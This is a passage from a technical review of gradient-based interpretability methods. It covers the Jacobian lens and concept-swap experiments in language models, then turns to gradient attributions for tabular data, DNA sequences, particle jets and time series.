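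Across 50 such two-step prompts, exchanging the intermediate concepts produced the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This exchange took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. That makes it less likely that the exchange worked because the vector for "ant" already contains some of the vector for "6".

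In a separate test, the researchers made concept vectors without the lens by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate concept. They then split each vector into a sum of at most 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part typically explained only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The averaged Jacobian therefore identifies a small part of the activation that has a large effect on these answers.

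A concept can appear in the readout without affecting the model's output on a task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the task was to continue the passage or to name a famous author in its language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. The language must have reached the continuation by another route, which the lens did not isolate.

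The exchanges also failed often when the same exchange, such as France for China, was reused on prompts that required different facts about the concept. They produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, and some concepts may have no direction that matches a single token.

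### Layers where the readout fails

In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts are mostly noise. In the last few layers, they switch from intermediate concepts to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words or the lens fails to read that content.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, propose that the lens is at fault. They start from a theorem known as Stein's lemma. If the activations h follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian of a function f equals the slope of the best linear fit to f:

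E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

For f(h) = h³ and a standard Gaussian h, the average derivative and the slope of the best linear fit are both 3. If h is always 1 or −1 instead, the average derivative is still 3, but the best linear fit has slope 1. So the average Jacobian can be far from the best linear fit if the activations are not Gaussian, and even the best linear fit misses any curvature. In Qwen3-8B, both errors grew with distance from the output, which would explain the failure in early layers.

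This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a lens that fits the output well isn't necessarily good at finding concepts. The tuned lens, another earlier method, trains a linear map plus an offset at each layer to match the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that, of the three lenses, the tuned lens was best at predicting the next token and the Jacobian lens was worst. But the Jacobian lens was best at recovering known intermediate concepts on all six prompt sets. The tuned lens tended to return the final answer instead, because an activation that contains "spider" is already good evidence for "8". The tuned lens can use that association because it is fitted by regression, whereas the Jacobian lens uses derivatives, which measure how the output changes when the activation changes.

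Yan and colleagues also found that a small minority of position pairs accounts for most of the squared size of the Jacobians. Keeping only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians improved the readouts. The average therefore reflects some contexts more than others, and the positions that dominate it affect which concepts it reveals.

### Reproductions and a negative result

Anthropic asked an outside interpretability researcher for a public review. The reviewer found the experiments on multi-step reasoning the most convincing and reproduced several of the paper's results on Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over only 25 prompts. On some prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the depth-based control may not hold everywhere. The reviewer recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, which seems right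 because the lens is a noisy average restricted to single tokens.

Open code and precomputed lenses make the basic readout easy to check. *J-Space* (2026) tested a lens averaged over 616 Wikipedia extracts on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top token from layer 22 to layer 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. This is a single example, but the model is from a different developer.

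*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) extends the lens to Mamba models, which carry information from token to token in a recurrent state instead of using attention. Wang and Reid recovered known intermediate concepts from both the residual stream and the recurrent state, but swapping one concept for another changed the models' answers only to a limited and variable extent. In two-step tasks, a modified form of the edit often made the model output the new concept itself instead of the answer that follows from it. For example, if the edit replaces Brazil with Mexico in a question about the country's language, the answer should become "Spanish", but this error would produce "Mexico". A vector built from derivatives of token scores can evidently make a model output a word without making it use the concept to work out the answer.

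A test on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens by how highly each ranked the token that the model itself would predict next. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the 124-million-parameter version and at 22 of 23 in the 355-million-parameter version. Gurnee and colleagues had also found the Jacobian lens worse at predicting the next token, so this conflicts less with Anthropic's results than it seems to. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the next several tokens, which is harder to explain because its average includes effects on later positions.

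Neither GPT-2 measure tests whether the Jacobian lens finds an intermediate concept that the model does not output. GPT-2 is also an unusually favourable case for the logit lens, which failed completely on BLOOM and OPT in earlier work cited by *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). Omitting the first 16 tokens of each text from the average improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 1,900, and omitting 32 improved it to about 400, but the logit lens remained far ahead. The GPT-2 result is good evidence that averaged Jacobians do not improve every kind of readout, especially in small models, but it does not contradict the experiments in which exchanging concepts changed an answer.

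### One prompt or an average over many

Averaging can remove a strong effect entirely. Suppose the Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0, 3) in one context, and (1, 0) and (0, −3) in another. The average has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The second input direction has three times the effect of the first in both contexts, but it vanishes from the average because its sign changes. (An average gradient outer product would keep it.)

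Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this precise. For an input direction v of length one, they write the size of the averaged response as a product:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) ρ_τ(v) ρ_c(v)

The magnitude a is the average size of the response in individual contexts. The two coherence factors lie between 0 and 1. The factor ρ_τ is high if the response points the same way at different later positions, and ρ_c is high if it points the same way in different contexts. In the example, the first direction has a = 1 and ρ_c = 1, while the second has a = 3 and ρ_c = 0. The lens therefore gives more weight to directions with consistent effects, such as those representing a document's topic, than to directions whose effects depend on the context. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the singular values of the average Jacobian differed visibly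 from those of individual Jacobians.

The average Jacobian over many prompts can stabilize even if the individual Jacobians have very little in common. Suppose each Jacobian is the sum of a matrix shared by all prompts and a matrix specific to its prompt, and the prompt-specific matrices are all the same size and unrelated to each other and to the shared one. If the shared matrix accounts for only 3% of each Jacobian's squared size, averaging a thousand Jacobians divides the squared size of the prompt-specific part by about a thousand, so the shared matrix accounts for about 97% of the average's squared size. The average can therefore be a stable property of the model and still describe almost nothing of what the model does near any one prompt.

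The Jacobian lens produces a readout of "spider" by applying a map averaged over many prompts to an activation from one prompt. The readout shows that the activation contains something that, in general, makes the model more likely to say "spider". Only an intervention on the same prompt can show that the model uses it there, and such interventions succeed often but not reliably. The Jacobian lens therefore gives evidence about a tendency averaged over many contexts, while the detached Jacobian exactly accounts for one output at one input, so neither is a local linear model of how the network represents a class around a particular text.

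## Tables, DNA sequences and other data without image structure

In photographs, nearby pixels are related, all pixels share the same brightness scale, and people can judge whether a gradient looks like a dog. A table of loan applicants has none of these properties. The column next to income may contain age or a postcode, each column has its own unit, and people cannot recognise a good borrower in a list of derivatives. Many tables also have too few rows to trace out a continuous surface, so there may be no tangent space to compare the gradient with. The appearance question therefore mostly does not apply, but the prediction and evidence questions still do, and in some sciences established knowledge helps to answer them.

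### Income, age and the choice of unit

Suppose a bank's model computes the log-odds of repayment as 0.00004 times income in dollars plus 0.05 times age in years. The derivative for age is 1,250 times the derivative for income. If the bank records income in units of $10,000 instead, the predictions stay the same, but the derivative for income becomes 0.4, eight times the derivative for age.

The direction of steepest ascent, the singular vectors and the average gradient outer product also change with the units, because they treat one unit of any column as equal to one unit of any other. The cosine between gradient and input changes with the units as well, and the table shows it for a 40-year-old who earns $50,000.

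| Unit of income | Input | Gradient | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | (50,000, 40) | (0.00004, 0.05) | 0.002 |
| $1,000 | (50, 40) | (0.04, 0.05) | 0.98 |
| $10,000 | (5, 40) | (0.4, 0.05) | 0.25 |

Normal alignment, where each class gradient is a multiple of the input, can therefore appear or disappear with a change of units.

The usual remedy is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are $30,000 and 15 years, the derivatives become 1.2 for income and 0.75 for age. These values depend on who is in the table. In a table of students whose ages have a standard deviation of 3 years, the derivative for age would be 0.15. A few very rich applicants could raise the standard deviation of income to $100,000 and the derivative for income to 4.

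Standardisation also shrinks the derivatives of rare yes-or-no columns. If 1% of patients have a condition that raises the log-odds of a disease by 2, the standardised derivative is only 0.2. That reasonably measures how much the condition contributes to differences between patients, but it understates the effect on a patient who has the condition.

Multiplying each derivative by the input's value gives a result that doesn't depend on the size of the unit but still depends on where zero is on the scale. A body temperature of 37 °C with a derivative of 1 per degree Celsius contributes 37. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature contributes 98.6 × 5/9, or about 55.

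A more reliable approach is to measure how the output changes when an input takes another realistic value. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for heart recordings. It replaces whole waves of the heartbeat with plausible alternatives from a generator, and does the same for the patient's age and sex. All the effects are in log-odds, so the effect of a wave can be compared with the effect of age. The result still depends on the choice of replacement, and Menadjiev and colleagues argue that this choice often dominated the explanation in earlier methods, which used flat lines or noise.

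### DNA letters and the simplex

Networks that read DNA usually receive four numbers for each position in the sequence, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T. In this one-hot encoding, the number for the letter present is 1 and the others are 0. The four numbers sum to 1, so they lie on a three-dimensional simplex in a four-dimensional space, but the gradient can point off the simplex, where no sequence exists.

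Adding 10(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1) to the network's output doesn't change the output for any sequence, because the bracket is always zero, but it raises all four derivatives by 10. Training data can't rule out such a term. In the first layer, for example, adding the same amount to all four weights at one position has the same effect as raising the bias by that amount.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove the part of the gradient at right angles to the simplex. The unit vector in that direction is n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), so the corrected gradient at a position is

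G − (G·n)n

which amounts to subtracting the mean of the four derivatives from each of them.

Suppose two positions in a DNA sequence both contain an A. The derivatives for A, C, G and T are (5, 3, 4, 4) at the first position and (2, −2, 0, 0) at the second. The correction changes the first list to (1, −1, 0, 0) and leaves the second as it is. Before the correction, the A at the first position seems more important because its derivative is 5, compared with 2 at the second. The correction lowers that 5 to 1, so the A at the second position then seems more important.

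The corrected order matches the local linear model's predictions for mutations, in which replacing A with C lowers the output by 2 at the first position and by 4 at the second. The correction doesn't change these predictions, because a mutation lowers one of the four numbers by as much as it raises another. It matters only when someone interprets the derivatives individually. It also doesn't make the linear model accurate for a whole mutation, which is a large step. *In silico* mutagenesis, which runs the network on each mutated sequence, avoids both problems but needs three extra runs per position.

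### How much the correction helps

Majdandzic and Koo (2021), in *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models*, tested the method on 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters. They had planted motifs (short patterns that DNA-binding proteins recognise) in the sequences, so they knew the right answer. They trained four convolutional designs 50 times each, and the correction consistently brought the gradients closer to the planted motifs. The 2021 paper describes the improvement as "small, but significant", while the 2023 paper, which uses a very similar test, describes it as substantial.

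The geometry supports the more modest description for most positions. If the true pattern lies along the simplex and the gradient makes an angle θ with the simplex, the correction can raise their cosine similarity by at most 1 − cos θ. At the motif positions of one network, the angles had a standard deviation of about 25 degrees, an angle at which the limit is 0.09. The limit is 0.5 at 60 degrees, so a few positions can improve a great deal.

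Majdandzic and colleagues found angles between the gradient and the simplex above 30 degrees at 20% to 40% of positions, above 45 degrees at 10% to 20%, and above 60 degrees at 5% to 15%. Because the simplex spans three of the four dimensions, random directions would exceed these angles about 39%, 18% and 6% of the time. By this comparison, the gradients are hardly better aligned with the simplex than random directions, although the authors conclude that the learned functions largely align with it. Networks initialized with larger random weights had larger off-simplex gradients, which suggests that much of the off-simplex component remains from initialization.

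The evidence from real DNA is weaker. The researchers had no ground truth for data on where proteins bind, so they used the average gradient of 50 networks as the reference. Averaging cancels random off-simplex components, so removing them from one network's gradient should bring it closer to the average whether or not the network has found the right motifs. Corrected gradients from several published models also matched known motifs more cleanly, but the researchers selected some of these examples because the improvement was easy to see.

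The same correction works for protein sequences, which use 20 letters, and for any one-hot encoded column in a table. Standardising the one-hot columns tilts the simplex, so one has to convert the derivatives back to the original scale before subtracting the mean.

### Modular addition and sparse tables

Modular addition is a task with discrete inputs. The network receives two whole numbers and returns the remainder after dividing their sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 7 gives 3.

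Walker and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to solve sums and tracked its centroid alignment with the token embeddings. Alignment rose as the transformer learned to solve sums outside its training set. This links the Jacobian to generalisation in a task without images, but it provides little evidence about classes. The centroid is the sum of the Jacobian's rows, so it describes only the average logit, which has no effect on the softmax output.

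They also tested their penalty on the Jacobian's size in a separate, fully connected network that learned addition modulo 61. Over ten random starts, the average time to reach 99% test accuracy fell from 265 epochs to 166. The gain was larger for a task in which the label depends on whether the sum of the first three of 40 bits is even or odd, where the time to reach 90% fell from 2,000 epochs to 101. As in their task with 40,000 coordinates, perfect alignment would be a poor standard for judging the evidence, because the three relevant bits would hold on average only 7.5% of the squared length of a gradient with a random direction.

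Walker and colleagues also count most tables as sparse, because their columns differ in meaning, scale and distribution and they have few rows for their complexity. Their Recursive Feature Alignment Machines adapt Recursive Feature Machines, the kernel method that learns a matrix M from its own gradients, by starting M at the covariance matrix of the data instead of the identity. The table gives averages over a large collection of tabular datasets.

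| Method | Test accuracy | Successful attacks | Normal alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Feature Machines | 84.9% | 71.6% | 0.31 |
| Recursive Feature Alignment Machines | 83.2% | 68.3% | 0.38 |

The attack rate counts only rows that the model classified correctly before the attack. Of all test rows, roughly 24% were still classified correctly after the attack with the original method and 26% with the new one. The effect had a standard deviation of 14 points across datasets, so robustness must have fallen on many of them.

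The higher alignment is partly a result of the choice of starting matrix. The gradient of such a kernel machine is M times another vector, so starting from the covariance matrix turns the gradients towards the directions in which the rows vary most. Haufe and colleagues used the same multiplication by the covariance matrix to convert filters into patterns.

Robustness also has a less clear meaning for tables than for images. The attacks had a size of 1.0, which makes sense only if the columns share a scale. The attacks can also produce impossible rows, such as an applicant with 1.4 children.

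On a second collection of 51 tasks, Walker and colleagues tried five mixtures of the identity and the covariance matrix. The identity alone was best on 34 tasks. On the other 17, including some covariance reduced the validation error by 5.27% on average. Some of this reduction is probably luck, because they used the same validation error to choose the mixture.

### Particle jets and known physics

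Particle physics offers a better check on what a classifier's derivatives mean. A quark or gluon ejected from a collision at the Large Hadron Collider produces a jet, a narrow spray of particles. Gluons radiate more strongly than quarks, so their jets usually contain more particles. *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (Kuntz, Plehn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the directions to which a classifier is most sensitive match this theory.

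1. A trained network summarises each simulated jet in 64 numbers, and an autoencoder compresses these to two, so that every jet is a point in a plane.
2. At each point, the researchers find the direction in which the class probabilities change most. It is the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix, Σₖ pₖ ∇log pₖ (∇log pₖ)ᵀ, which resembles an average gradient outer product over classes instead of inputs.
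3. They move along this direction and see which of eight standard physical variables changes most in the decoder's output.

The matrix uses log-probabilities, so adding the same function to every logit does not change it. Standardising the variables makes their derivatives comparable, as Kuntz and colleagues note for a simpler example.

The number of particles was the most important variable for separating quark jets from gluon jets, as theory predicts, but in some regions the radial spread of the energy or the way the jet fragments mattered more. A second test used jets with one main prong (from quarks or gluons), two (from Z bosons) and three (from top quarks). The variable that distinguishes one prong from two mattered most for separating quark or gluon jets from Z boson jets, and the variable that distinguishes two from three mattered most for separating Z boson jets from top quark jets.

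This is good evidence that derivatives can identify meaningful class differences, but the test is narrow. It takes derivatives with respect to two learned coordinates rather than the particles the classifier receives. Its decoder can return only variables that the researchers chose, so it could not reveal whether the classifier relies on a flaw in the simulation.

Kuntz and colleagues also measured how well the classifier's sensitive directions matched the decoder's. The match was very close at all the class boundaries but much weaker deep inside the quark and gluon region of the three-class test. (Two random directions in a plane would average 0.5 on this measure, so high scores are easy to get.) The researchers consider the mismatch harmless because the classification is stable in that region. However, someone who wants to know why a typical jet received its label needs an explanation there,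 where the classifier's derivatives are small.

A simplified example with the digits 1 and 7 shows another limit of local derivatives. Over most of the region for 7, moving in the sensitive direction mainly changed the length of the top line. But a strongly tilted 7 also has to rotate to become a 1, and the local derivative does not show this rotation.

### Time series with planted patterns

In a time series, neighbouring values are related, but a single time step rarely means anything on its own. Menadjiev and colleagues show a heartbeat in which two samples have the same height but belong to different waves, which a cardiologist would interpret differently.

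Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, planted level shifts, pulses, sine waves and trends at random places in noisy series of 150 steps. The two classes contained the same kind of pattern, but in one class it was either twice as strong or twice as long. The table shows how well three methods located the pattern, averaged over the eight datasets and both classes. A random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Occlusion replaces parts of the series and measures the change in output.

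| Network | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| InceptionTime | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The plain gradient did at least as well as the more elaborate methods, though none did well. Its scores ranged from about 0 to 0.75, averaging 0.38 for the class with the stronger or longer pattern and 0.22 for the other. Part of the gap between the classes may come from the scoring. If a sine wave lasts 60 steps in one class and 30 in the other, the absence of the wave's second half identifies the class with the shorter wave, but that evidence lies outside the window that counts as correct.

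Baer and colleagues also replaced the time steps ranked most important and measured how far the predicted probability fell. On this test, the class with the weaker or shorter pattern scored higher in six of the eight datasets, but the other class scored higher in seven when the maps were compared with the planted locations. Rank correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. A map's score on the replacement test is therefore a poor guide to whether it finds the evidence.

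Planted patterns are imperfect ground truth. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for making datasets with planted patterns, warns that the procedure can accidentally give the classes different statistics, which a network may use instead of the pattern. This can happen when each series is standardised separately. For example, if a level shift covers 40% of a series whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, standardisation reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.90 for a shift of height 1 and to 0.71 for a shift of height 2. If the classes differ in shift height, every time step then carries some information about the class, so a gradient outside the planted window may be correct.

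### Faults of the encoding and faults of the data

Changing how the columns are written, without changing any prediction, often reveals an encoding fault. If the ranking of the inputs changes when income is in thousands of dollars, the ranking depended on the unit, and stating a meaningful step for each column fixes this. If the ranking changes when one adds a multiple of the sum of the four DNA numbers, subtracting their mean fixes it. Using the same mean and standard deviation for every series avoids the leaks caused by standardising each series separately.

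Other faults remain after such corrections. A model that uses age to correct a blood pressure reading still gives weight to age after standardisation, even if age has no connection with the disease. DNA has no base between A and C, so even after the off-simplex part of the gradient is removed, finding a mutation's effect still requires running the network on the mutated sequence. Many different functions fit a table with few rows equally well, and their gradients can differ even along directions in which real rows vary.

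Mixing columns can hide a data fault without repairing it. For example, replacing blood pressure with its excess over the normal value for the patient's age lets a model make the same predictions without a separate weight on age. The model still depends on age as much as before, because the new column contains the age correction.
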